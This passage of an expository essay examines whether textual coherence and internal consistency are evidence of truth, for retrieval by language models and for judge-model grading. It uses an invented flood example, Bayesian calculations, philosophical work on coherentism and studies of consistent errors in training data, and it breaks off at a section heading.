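# Text coherence and internal consistency as signals of trust for language models

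## What coherence, consistency, fluency and reliability mean

Text coherence and internal consistency are properties of writing that readers use to judge how far to believe it. A text is internally consistent when no two of its statements contradict each other. It is coherent when its parts also fit together and support one another. Courts, editors and teachers have long looked for both, partly because they can check for them using only the text.

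The check has two further uses with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one, a model answers a question from documents it has retrieved, say through a web search, and has to weigh them when they differ. In the other, a person or a second language model, called a judge model, grades what a model has written. Retrieved documents come from many writers of unknown quality, some of whom may write with retrieval in mind. A graded answer comes from a single known system, whose developers may train the next version on the grades.

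### One flood, three accounts

An invented example helps distinguish the notions. On the night of 3 March, a river overflowed at the town of Eastmere. The water peaked at 4.1 metres and entered 240 houses, 150 on the north bank and 90 on the south. Three writers describe the event.

- Account A gives all of this correctly.
- Account B gives the same description in its text, including the 240 houses. Its table, however, lists 150 houses on the north bank and 60 on the south, for a total of 210. The writer mistyped one figure and the total followed.
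- Account C is an invention. In it a dam bursts at noon and the wave enters 80 houses, 50 on the north bank and 30 on the south. Eastmere has no dam, but the figures add up.

### Contradiction, consistency and coherence

A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true in the same sense. The qualification goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), his law of non-contradiction rules out only that something both holds and fails to hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. "The water stood at 3 metres" and "the water stood at 4.1 metres" are compatible if the first describes midnight and the second dawn.

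Logicians also distinguish contradictories from contraries. Contradictories, such as "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting", are pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. "The dog is all black" and "the dog is all white" are contraries, because the dog may be brown. The two totals in account B are also contraries, so a reader who notices the conflict learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one, and both may be wrong.

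Strict logic is awkward to apply to contradictions in ordinary prose. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) therefore counted two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together, even if both could be true in some possible world. They collected 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and mismatched numbers were the most common type, at 29%. But the looser standard also includes pairs that a careful reader would consider compatible. One of their numeric examples pairs a report that an explosion killed more than 50 civilians with an investigation that had found 28 confirmed dead so far. Both can be true because deaths take time to confirm.

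Coherence requires more than the absence of contradictions. The linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed three conditions for it in 1980, which Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *CoheSentia*, turned into a scheme for rating machine-written stories. Cohesion requires formal links between sentences, such as connecting words or pronouns with a clear referent. Consistency requires that each sentence can be true in the same world as the earlier ones. Relevance requires that sentences bear on the topic and on each other. A list of true but unrelated facts about Eastmere would be consistent but would lack cohesion and relevance. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) distinguishes, in a footnote, cohesion, which concerns surface forms, from coherence, which concerns the overall meaning and flow of ideas.

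Maimon and Tsarfaty also measured which faults matter to readers. Trained raters read 500 stories by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one sentence at a time, marked the reasons for any incoherence, and then scored each story as a whole. The final score correlated at −0.81 with the number of cohesion faults, −0.63 with consistency faults and −0.44 with relevance faults. They concluded that people judge coherence more by form than by content. The correlations fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because cohesion faults were also the most frequent, and a rare fault can correlate weakly with the score even if each instance lowers the score a lot. They also counted clashes with the rater's knowledge of the world as consistency faults, although these are faults of accuracy. By that definition, any rater who knew there was no dam would mark account C as inconsistent.

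These definitions are hard to apply to some kinds of writing. A novel about a flood at Eastmere may be consistent and coherent throughout while most of its sentences are false, and nobody objects, because the novelist doesn't offer them as fact. The novel meets Reinhart's condition because all of it would be true in one imaginable world, and account C meets it for the same reason.

Consistency is harder to judge when a text contains corrections. Suppose an engineer writes in her notebook that a gauge read 3.8 metres, and below it that she misread the gauge and the figure was 4.1. A program that compares sentences in pairs would report a contradiction. But she has withdrawn the first figure, so the statements she still stands by are consistent, and the correction is a reason to trust her more. De Marneffe and colleagues named such updates, for example to a rising death toll, as one of the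 two main reasons why contradictions occur in real texts.

Their other main reason was that parties can have divergent views. Suppose a reporter quotes two residents of Eastmere, one who heard a siren and another who is sure there was none. If she quotes both correctly, her report contains no contradiction, because she asserts only that each of them said so. De Marneffe and colleagues chose to mark such pairs as contradictory anyway, while granting that both sentences can be true. That suits an analyst looking for discrepancies to follow up, but as a test of whom to trust, it would penalise the reporter for talking to a second witness.

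### Fluency and perplexity

Fluency is the ease with which readers take in a text, or with which a model predicts it, whatever the text is about. Its machine counterpart is low perplexity. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) for the probability that the model gave to the k-th token of a text in view of the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, with the sum running from k = 1 to n,

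perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, the same as if it gave equal probability to ten possible tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1.

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. It reflects truth only so far as the training data made true continuations more likely than false ones. The training data does this well for the capital of France but hardly at all for a flood in a small town, where "240 houses" and "80 houses" will be about equally probable. Averaging over tokens further weakens perplexity as a measure of truth. Suppose a 200-token text has one wrong digit, to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, when the right digit would have had 0.5. The error raises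 the average in the exponent by log(500)/200, or about 0.03, and the perplexity by about 3%.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme form of this for copying strings of zeros and ones, a task where errors are unambiguous. Their result covers Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, under common assumptions about how the model encodes positions. If such a model copies some pattern with full certainty at every length, it will copy certain other strings wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity on them approaches zero, the best possible value, as the strings grow. A long row of zeros and the same row with a final 1 show how this happens. As the row grows, the last digit affects the model's predictions less, so the model eventually writes another 0 instead of the 1, and one mistake among thousands of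 symbols barely changes the average. The team saw the same trend, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The theorem is about copying and extends to false statements in prose only by analogy, but the averaging works the same way in both.

People still use perplexity in grading. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making judge models' verdicts agree with one another, and one version of it breaks ties by perplexity. The judge model processes the two answers in both orders, and the method keeps the verdict from the order with lower perplexity. This may well make verdicts more uniform, but the tie-break itself doesn't check whether either answer is true.

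### Credibility, reliability and trust signals

The accuracy of a text is the share of its statements that are true. The reliability of a source is the share of true statements among everything it asserts, so a single text is only a small sample. Credibility is how believable someone judges a text or source to be, so unlike accuracy and reliability, it depends on the reader. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers on the subject in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* and found no single accepted definition, though most are close to believability.

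| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally consistent | yes | no | yes |
| Coherent | yes | flawed | yes |
| Fluent | yes | yes | yes |
| Accurate | fully | mostly | no |
| Credible to a reader who checks only for contradictions | yes | less | yes |
| Source reliable | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A matches C in consistency but B in accuracy. A reader who has no way to ask anyone in Eastmere about the dam can see only how consistent they are, but wants to know how accurate they are.

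Whatever such a reader can observe and uses to decide how far to believe a text is a trust signal. Srba and colleagues speak of credibility signals, by which they mean small pieces of information that serve as evidence in an assessment of credibility. How good a signal is depends on how much more often it turns up with reliable texts than with unreliable ones, and the likelihood ratio expresses exactly that:

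likelihood ratio = P(signal | reliable text) / P(signal | unreliable text)

By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds that the text is reliable by this ratio. If 60% of reliable texts on a subject name their author and 20% of unreliable ones do, the ratio is 3, and a reader who began at even odds should move to three to one, a probability of 75%. A signal with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

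One of the two mostly true flood accounts is consistent, and so is the only false one. The ratio for consistency is therefore 0.5 to 1, or one half, which would make consistency a reason for suspicion. The three accounts were made up to illustrate a point, so they are not evidence about texts in general, but they do show that the ratio depends on the population of texts as well as on the signal. Estimating the value of a consistency check under realistic assumptions takes a longer calculation.

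The two uses of the check differ in how much the texts vary. Web documents vary widely in writing quality, so a signal could separate them. Answers from one language model vary much less. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026), a judge model scored 960 answers from three small models for coherence alone, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 872 of them full marks, so the score can do little to separate the true answers from the false ones.

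### Coherence and factuality in grading prompts

People who build automatic graders now mostly treat coherence and truth as separate criteria, and say so in their instructions to judge models. Wang and colleagues use one prompt for factuality, which covers correct and verifiable claims, and another for coherence, which covers logical flow, consistent argument and readability. The judge in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) scores a summary from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, on completeness, and on coherence and fluency together. In medicine, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) defines coherence as an intelligible and internally connected account, and reserves the lowest mark for reasoning that is disjointed or contradicts itself.

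An older coherence prompt, which Razdan and Balamurugan inherited from earlier research, instructs the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct, but also describes a perfect answer as one with "no hallucinations", that is, no made-up facts. A judge cannot follow both instructions. Razdan and Balamurugan replaced the prompt to separate coherence from factual accuracy. Under the new prompt, a false or fabricated claim does not affect the coherence score, but an internal contradiction can lower it. Account C would score well and account B would lose points, as the definitions require. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) still reproduces the older wording as its coherence measure.

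Fluency has been harder to separate from consistency. The coherence prompt in *Model vs. User* (2026) lists internal consistency alongside grammar and natural language, and the judge gives one score for all of them, so a fluent answer that contradicts itself could score the same as a clumsy but consistent one. Other designers try to keep polish from affecting the score at all. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge not to reward confident wording or style for their own sake, and not to assume that a plausible claim is correct. Under its instructions, an answer whose central claim is materially wrong should normally score below 40, however well it reads.

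*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compares four scores that a judge model gave to reasoning, across 54 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Coherence, faithfulness and utility rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Factuality was more distinct, but still correlated moderately with each of them, at 0.35 to 0.61. These correlations compare whole sets of answers. Better models may score higher on both coherence and factuality even if coherence doesn't help identify which of their individual answers are true.

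### The argument for trusting coherent text

If coherence and truth are different, a reader who uses coherence to judge truth needs an argument for doing so. That argument depends on all four of its premises.

1. Consistency is evidence of truth. Among the texts a reader actually meets, the likelihood ratio for consistency is above 1, in spite of accounts like C.
2. Evaluators detect inconsistency. A person or a judge model who goes through account B will notice that 240 and 210 don't match, including when the text and the table are many pages apart.
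3. Evaluators' trust follows consistency and not fluency. Having noticed the mismatch they believe account B less, and good prose doesn't win the trust back. Judge models have known biases that bear on this.
4. What holds of a text holds of its source, even when writers know that someone checks. Srba and colleagues describe the first half as common practice: if a post seems credible, assessors take the account that posted it to be credible too. The second half is more demanding, because the writer of account C can also add up a table before publishing it.

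## When coherence is evidence that a text is true

A reader can tell that at least one of the two totals in account B is false without asking anyone in Eastmere, because the totals contradict each other. But finding no contradiction doesn't prove that a text is true. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* discusses the general problem as the alternative systems objection: for any coherent system of beliefs, there can be others that are just as coherent and incompatible with it. Accounts A and C are each coherent but can't both be true, and checking each for internal consistency won't show the reader which to reject.

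Consistency can still be evidence of truth without being proof. A text that contradicts itself can't be wholly true, so setting such texts aside raises the share of wholly true texts among the rest. Suppose 5% of the texts on some subject are wholly true and 20% contradict themselves. Setting aside the contradictory texts raises the wholly true share from 5% to 5 in 80, or 6.25%. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, defends the claim that consistency and coherence each favour truth. But the gain in this example is small, and it concerns only error-free texts, which leaves out mostly accurate ones such as account B.

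### More detail, lower probability

Writers often make a text more coherent by adding details that explain the rest, but each added claim could be false. If a text makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The figure changes if the claims depend on each other, but adding a claim can never make the whole text more likely to be true.

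In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used this fact to argue that coherence is not truth-conducive, meaning that a more coherent set of beliefs need not be more likely to be true. In their example, as Olsson retells it, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then the detective learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The story is now much more coherent, but it includes an extra claim, so by the rule above it is less probable as a whole.

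Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that people want true beliefs, which is different from wanting a belief system that is true as a whole. In the example with ten claims, the chance that all ten are true is only 0.60, but a reader can expect 9.5 of them to be true, which is the more useful figure for someone who cares about accuracy.

Another reply accepts the goal but questions the calculation. The detective added a twin to the story because he had found evidence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly, two claims that fit together badly. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Before anyone speaks, "flightless bird" is more probable than "flightless bird and penguin", but what matters is how probable each is given the reports.

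An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose Tweety is equally likely to be any of 100 animals: 48 flying birds, one penguin, one other flightless bird, 49 flightless animals that aren't birds, and a bat. Each informant makes their report 80% of the time if it is true. If it is false, Jane and Carl each make theirs 10% of the time, and Rick makes his 1% of the time. After Jane and Carl report, the probability that both are right is about 0.14. After Rick also reports that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three are right is about 0.86. The longer story is more probable than the shorter one was because another informant reported the added detail.

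That reply depends on Rick. If Carl had noticed the clash with Jane's report and added the penguin himself to resolve it, the addition would deserve much less weight. The same is usually true when an author explains away a difficulty in his own text.

### The agreeing witnesses

The classic argument for trusting coherence comes from a 1946 book by the philosopher C. I. Lewis. He imagined relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so unless the witnesses are telling the truth, he wrote, "this agreement is highly unlikely". He compared agreement among false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

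A numerical example illustrates his argument. Suppose a robbery has ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the culprit 40% of the time and spreads her errors evenly over the other nine, so she names any particular innocent suspect with a probability of 0.6/9, or about 0.067. When she names Steve, the likelihood ratio for his guilt is 0.4/0.067, or 6. This raises the odds of his guilt from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 0.4. If a second, independent witness also names Steve, the odds rise by another factor of 6 to 36:9, a probability of 0.8. A third would raise the probability to 0.96, even though each witness is right only 40% of the time.

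The result depends on assumptions, one of which is that the witnesses report independently. If the second witness merely copies the first, the probability stays at 0.4, because his report would match the first whoever the culprit was. If he copies 10% of the time and otherwise judges for himself, the probability rises to only 0.66, and if he copies half the time, to only 0.47. Lewis wrote that if agreement counted regardless of how it came about, unreliable reporters would serve the truth whenever they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

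Another assumption is that each witness has some credibility on her own. With ten suspects, a witness who is right only 10% of the time does no better than picking a name at random. If two such witnesses both name Steve, the probability that he is guilty stays at 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if twenty named him.

The errors must also be spread across different wrong answers. In *Can we trust our memories?*, Olsson and Shogenji (2004) found that a strong link between agreement and truth depends on the principle of indifference, the rule of giving possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. The even spread of errors in the example is an assumption of that kind. Suppose instead that Steve's face is easily confused with other people's, and that half of all wrong identifications fall on him when he is innocent. Two independent witnesses who name him then raise the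 probability of his guilt from 0.1 to only about 0.17. If all the wrong identifications fall on him, their testimony lowers the probability from 0.1 to about 0.05.

### Lewis and BonJour on credibility

Lewis held that agreement can strengthen credibility but can't create it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed. In 1985 he defended the view that coherence is what justifies beliefs. He thought that enough coherence among the reports of independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, and that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

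On the usual reading of these claims, Lewis was right. Suppose a single witness's report of a claim A leaves the probability of A unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the witness is equally likely to make the report whether A is true or false, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1. If the witnesses are independent given the truth or falsity of A, their ratios multiply to 1, and their reports together also leave the probability of A unchanged. Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, recalls taking an argument of this kind to refute the coherence theory.

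He later revised the assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new version requires only that a report provide no support when the other witness fails to confirm it, and it uses a looser definition of independence. He showed that agreement can raise the probability of A under these conditions. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche 2010) offers another response, which reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim's probability at 0.5. But if there are ten suspects, a witness who raises the probability of Steve's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5 has already supplied a good deal of evidence. A second witness like her would raise it to 0.9, and Lewis could accept that without changing his view.

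Whichever side of this dispute is right, a text by one author rarely meets Lewis's conditions. Its sentences come from the same memory, and the author can adjust each to fit the others. If he wrongly believes that a dam burst, the time of the burst, the height of the wave and the number of flooded houses may all follow from that one mistake. The exception is a text that collects separate testimony, such as a reporter's account of ten residents interviewed one by one. The residents' agreement is then evidence, but the reader has to trust that they spoke independently and that the reporter left nobody out.

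### Agreement too perfect to trust

More agreement among witnesses isn't always better evidence, even when each witness answers separately. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates what happens when a hidden fault may affect all the witnesses at once. In its model of a police line-up, the suspect starts out equally likely to be guilty or innocent. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are faulty, for instance because the suspect stands out from the others, and in those each witness picks him 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

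The probability of guilt is 79% with one witness and about 94% with three who agree. It then falls as more witnesses agree, to about 59% with ten and about 52% with thirteen, which is close to the starting probability. In a fair line-up, some witnesses will fail to identify even a guilty man, so a long run of unanimous identifications suggests that the line-up is faulty. The same effect occurs with Steve's face, except that here nobody knows in advance whether the fault is present.

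Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the court acquitted a defendant if its judges condemned him unanimously. Capital cases had 23 judges, and in their model 23 unanimous votes are weak evidence of guilt. They acknowledge that the model ignores discussion among judges. Their numbers also depend heavily on the fault they assume, which is either absent or biases every witness equally. But even with different numbers, once a common cause could explain the agreement, further witnesses mostly add evidence for that cause. A reader who finds the same odd figure on ten web pages should wonder whether the pages share a source.

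### Measures of coherence and the impossibility theorems

So far coherence has meant that witnesses say the same thing. Philosophers have also tried to measure how well different claims fit together. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a formula in 1999 that compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if they were independent:

C(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ))

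The sign ∧ means "and". A value above 1 means that the claims are true together more often than expected by chance, and a value below 1 means that they tend to exclude each other. Olsson compares this with a measure of overlap, which is the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Both measures are given below for three pairs of reports, assuming ten equally likely suspects.

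| What the two witnesses report | Probability that both are true | Shogenji's measure | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: Steve | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Both: Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| One: Steve, Martin or David. The other: Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Shogenji's measure gives higher scores to agreement on something specific, while overlap measures agreement regardless of how specific it is. Olsson thinks both may be legitimate, the first as a measure of how striking an agreement is and the second as a measure of how complete it is. A higher score on either measure does not mean a higher prior probability that both reports are true, as the table shows.

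A fairer test would consider the probability of the claims after the witnesses have testified, and would assume that the witnesses are independent and equally credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that even under these conditions, no coherence measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable.

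In a small example of the idea behind Olsson's proof, two witnesses name the same man. Each either saw the culprit and names him, or saw nothing and picks a suspect at random. Shogenji's measure gives their agreement a score of 10 if there are ten suspects and 2 if there are two. If each witness has a 40% chance of having seen the culprit, the accused is guilty with a probability of 0.87 among ten suspects and 0.84 among two, so the more coherent case is also the more probable. If the chance is only 10%, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.60, so the more coherent case is the less probable. A coherence measure doesn't take the witnesses' reliability into account, so whichever case it ranks higher will be the less probable one at one of these two levels of reliability.

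The overlap measure gives both cases a score of 1, so it ranks neither above the other. Bovens and Hartmann's proof also applies to this measure. They constructed two sets of three claims, with the same prior probability of all three being true, and showed that the reliability of the sources determines which set is more probable after the reports. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they accept the consequence and say that one set is at least as coherent as another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability, which leaves some pairs of sets unranked.

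The theorems rule out a guarantee that higher coherence means higher probability, but the two may still tend to go together. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a measure that combines the ideas behind Shogenji's and the overlap measure, and report that it tracks truth better than its rivals. They argue that coherence is probably the best guide to truth when more direct evidence is lacking. Olsson and Schubert, in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), asked whether coherence shows that the sources are reliable, and found that on Shogenji's measure it does in the most basic case. Schubert later proved that this does not hold in general for any measure.

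The theorems show that coherence doesn't guarantee truth even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable. For a reader of a single text, those conditions matter more than the result, because one author's statements usually aren't independent of each other.

### Random error and systematic error

Whether coherence is a useful rule of thumb depends on the kind of errors one faces. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated learners estimating how likely clouds, rain, a running sprinkler and wet grass are to occur together. Each learner drew a batch of observations in each of 50 rounds. Ordinary learners revised their estimates after every batch, while coherence learners rejected any revision that would make their picture of the most probable situation less coherent.

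Learners who filtered by coherence ended up considerably closer to the truth than those who did not when the simulation flipped 30% of the observed values at random and the learners began with roughly correct beliefs. With 5% of values flipped, the filter made little difference and often did slight harm. In another set of runs, some observations came from a biased source that distorted the probabilities in a fixed direction. The filter did not help at any setting in those runs, and it did the most damage to learners who had started with poor beliefs. Some of them moved away from the truth while learners without the filter approached it.

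These learners compare new evidence with what they already believe rather than checking a text against itself, but the result still fits the calculation about Steve. A check for consistency can catch random errors because they tend to clash with each other and with the facts, but it can miss errors that are all biased in the same direction, because those fit together.

Trpin and Justin give a historical example of each outcome. In 2011 physicists doubted a report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light because it didn't fit the theory of relativity, and it turned out that a faulty cable had caused the error. But after Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the charge of the electron in 1913, his successors spent decades discounting better measurements because those didn't match his.

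### Computing consistency across many claims

The measures above need a probability for every claim and every combination of claims, which nobody has for an ordinary text. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, propose starting from language models' judgements instead. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old, rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent), 100 times per pair. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave 0 to the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat". The second claim is false but doesn't contradict the first, so rating the pair 0 confuses consistency with truth. Huntsman and colleagues saw no such errors in GPT-4's ratings.

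Rating pairs of claims isn't enough, because every pair can be consistent while the group is not. For example, any two of the claims "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies" can be true together, but all three can't. To find such inconsistencies, Huntsman and colleagues use sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local pieces of information fit into a single whole. Each pair of claims that overlap in subject forms a local piece. The text is inconsistent as a whole if no assignment of true and false to all the claims respects every local piece, and the consistency radius measures how far the pieces are from fitting.

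A related method, maximum satisfiability, looks for the assignment of truth values that satisfies as many constraints as possible, giving more weight to the more important ones. This is computationally hard in general, but good approximations exist. The proposal is still a sketch, and its experiments cover only the pairwise ratings.

Huntsman and colleagues say that they aim at consistency rather than truth, and suggest anchoring the system with established facts. The anchoring is very important because a program that gave equal weight to every statement in accounts A and C, and kept the largest consistent set, would tend to favor the longer account. Whoever writes account C can always make it longer.

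### What a consistency check is worth

An argument that a single text is reliable because it is coherent therefore needs a basis other than Lewis's witnesses. The obvious candidate is carelessness, since writers who get facts wrong may also contradict themselves more often than writers who get them right. The larger that difference is, the more strongly a text's consistency suggests that it is reliable.

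Suppose that 10% of reliable texts and 30% of unreliable ones contain a contradiction. These figures are assumptions that moderately favour the check. A perfect detector would find a contradiction three times as often in unreliable texts, so finding one divides the odds of reliability by 3. Finding none multiplies them by 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29. A reader who began at even odds would put the probability of reliability at 25% after finding a contradiction and at 56% after finding none. Finding none is weak evidence of reliability because 70% of unreliable texts contain no contradiction either.

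Real detectors miss contradictions and report some that aren't there. Assume one that notices the contradiction in 64% of the texts that have one and raises a false alarm on 20% of those that don't. It will then report a contradiction with these probabilities:

P(report | reliable text) = 0.64 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.244

P(report | unreliable text) = 0.64 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.332

A report from the detector now divides the odds that a text is reliable by only 1.36, and no report multiplies them by 1.13. If the odds start even, the probability that the text is reliable falls to 42% after a report and rises to 53% without one. If reliable and unreliable texts were equally common, more than half of the detector's reports would be false alarms.

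| Detector | Report divides the odds of reliability by | No report multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| Finds 64%, no false alarms | 3.00 | 1.16 |
| Finds all, false alarms on 20% | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| Finds 64%, false alarms on 20% | 1.36 | 1.13 |

Someone who wants to treat reported contradictions as grounds for distrusting a text should first reduce false alarms, even if that means missing more contradictions, because false alarms make each report less reliable. Missed contradictions mainly weaken the evidence from finding none.

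Consistency is also better evidence in long texts than in short ones, provided the detector can handle the length and the writer hasn't used one to remove contradictions. Assume that each page of a reliable text has a 1% chance of introducing a contradiction and each page of an unreliable one 3.5%. For ten pages, this gives roughly the 10% and 30% above. For fifty pages, about 60% of reliable texts would still be free of contradictions but only 17% of unreliable ones, so a clean result from a perfect detector would multiply the odds that a text is reliable by about 3.6. Finding a contradiction would divide the odds by about 2.1, a smaller change than for ten pages, because many reliable texts of that length contain one.

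All these figures depend on unreliable texts contradicting themselves three times as often as reliable ones. If the rates were equal, even a perfect detector would have a likelihood ratio of 1. An unreliable text contradicts itself only if its errors conflict with each other or with something true in the text, so the detector would miss a wrong figure that the writer believes and repeats throughout.

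## Consistent errors in training data and in a model's own answers

A language model may learn from many texts that share the same mistake, and it may later give the same wrong answer every time someone asks. Researchers have measured how much harder repeated errors are to catch than scattered ones in both cases.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small Transformers from scratch on text in which every maths problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some training sets and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format, so neither frequency nor style favoured the correct ones.

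The usual test of which solution a trained model favours compares the probability it gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. This can be misleading when many wrong answers are possible. Suppose half the training answers to a problem are the correct one, 12, and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers. A model that reproduces these frequencies would give 12 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong number 0.05. It would seem to favour the correct answer in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

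Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take. A higher score means training favoured the correct answer beyond its frequency. The table gives this share and the older pairwise score for models of four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

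| Parameters | Random errors: share of correct answer | Random errors: pairwise score | One false rule: share of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer over random errors, and a separate training set with a different generator gave 59.4%. Models of every size showed no preference for the correct answer when the errors followed one consistent false rule. The scores in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

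The low scores of the smallest models against random errors don't show a preference for falsehood either, because small models spread some of their probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training. In a related experiment without any false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% of its probability to the correct answer, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million.

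So training filtered out some random errors but no consistent ones, much as the coherence filter did for Trpin and Justin's simulated learners. The difference grows when wrong answers outnumber right ones. With four random errors for each correct solution, the largest model in the table gave the correct answer 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. But when a consistent false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model rated the false answer above the correct one in 90% of pairs. The pairwise comparison is sound here because the rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

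Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of real and altered text rated the real paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### Errors a model can predict

A false system need not be a single rule to survive, provided the model can learn which error goes with which problem. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, each wrong solution added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. For comparison, he trained other models on wrong products drawn at random. He scored both groups of models against the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem.

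At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when a digit predicted them. The gap was similar in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Compared only with the wrong answer that the digit predicted, the correct answer still had a 65.1% share, so the result doesn't show that the models had switched to the false system. The share may have fallen below 50% because the models became less sure of the arithmetic in general, but the saved data can't distinguish that from a shift towards the false rule. The two groups of models also trained on different problems.

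One consistent false rule did lose to the correct answer. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the derivation correct. The correct answer scored 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. The false step may have conflicted with the correct arithmetic around it, which would make the rule less consistent than it looked, but nobody has tested this.

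An earlier version of the work made the stronger claim that models prefer truth because a true system is easier to compress than a jumble of errors. The main evidence came from training sets with several competing false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%. On the new measure, the correct answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the pairwise score rose only because the wrong answers' probability was split between more of them. Krestnikov withdrew that evidence, along with his claims that the preference appears at every model size and grows with the complexity of the false rule. The work is a single-author preprint on small models and mostly formal maths, and he makes no claims about commercial systems.

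### Do Transformers track only coherence?

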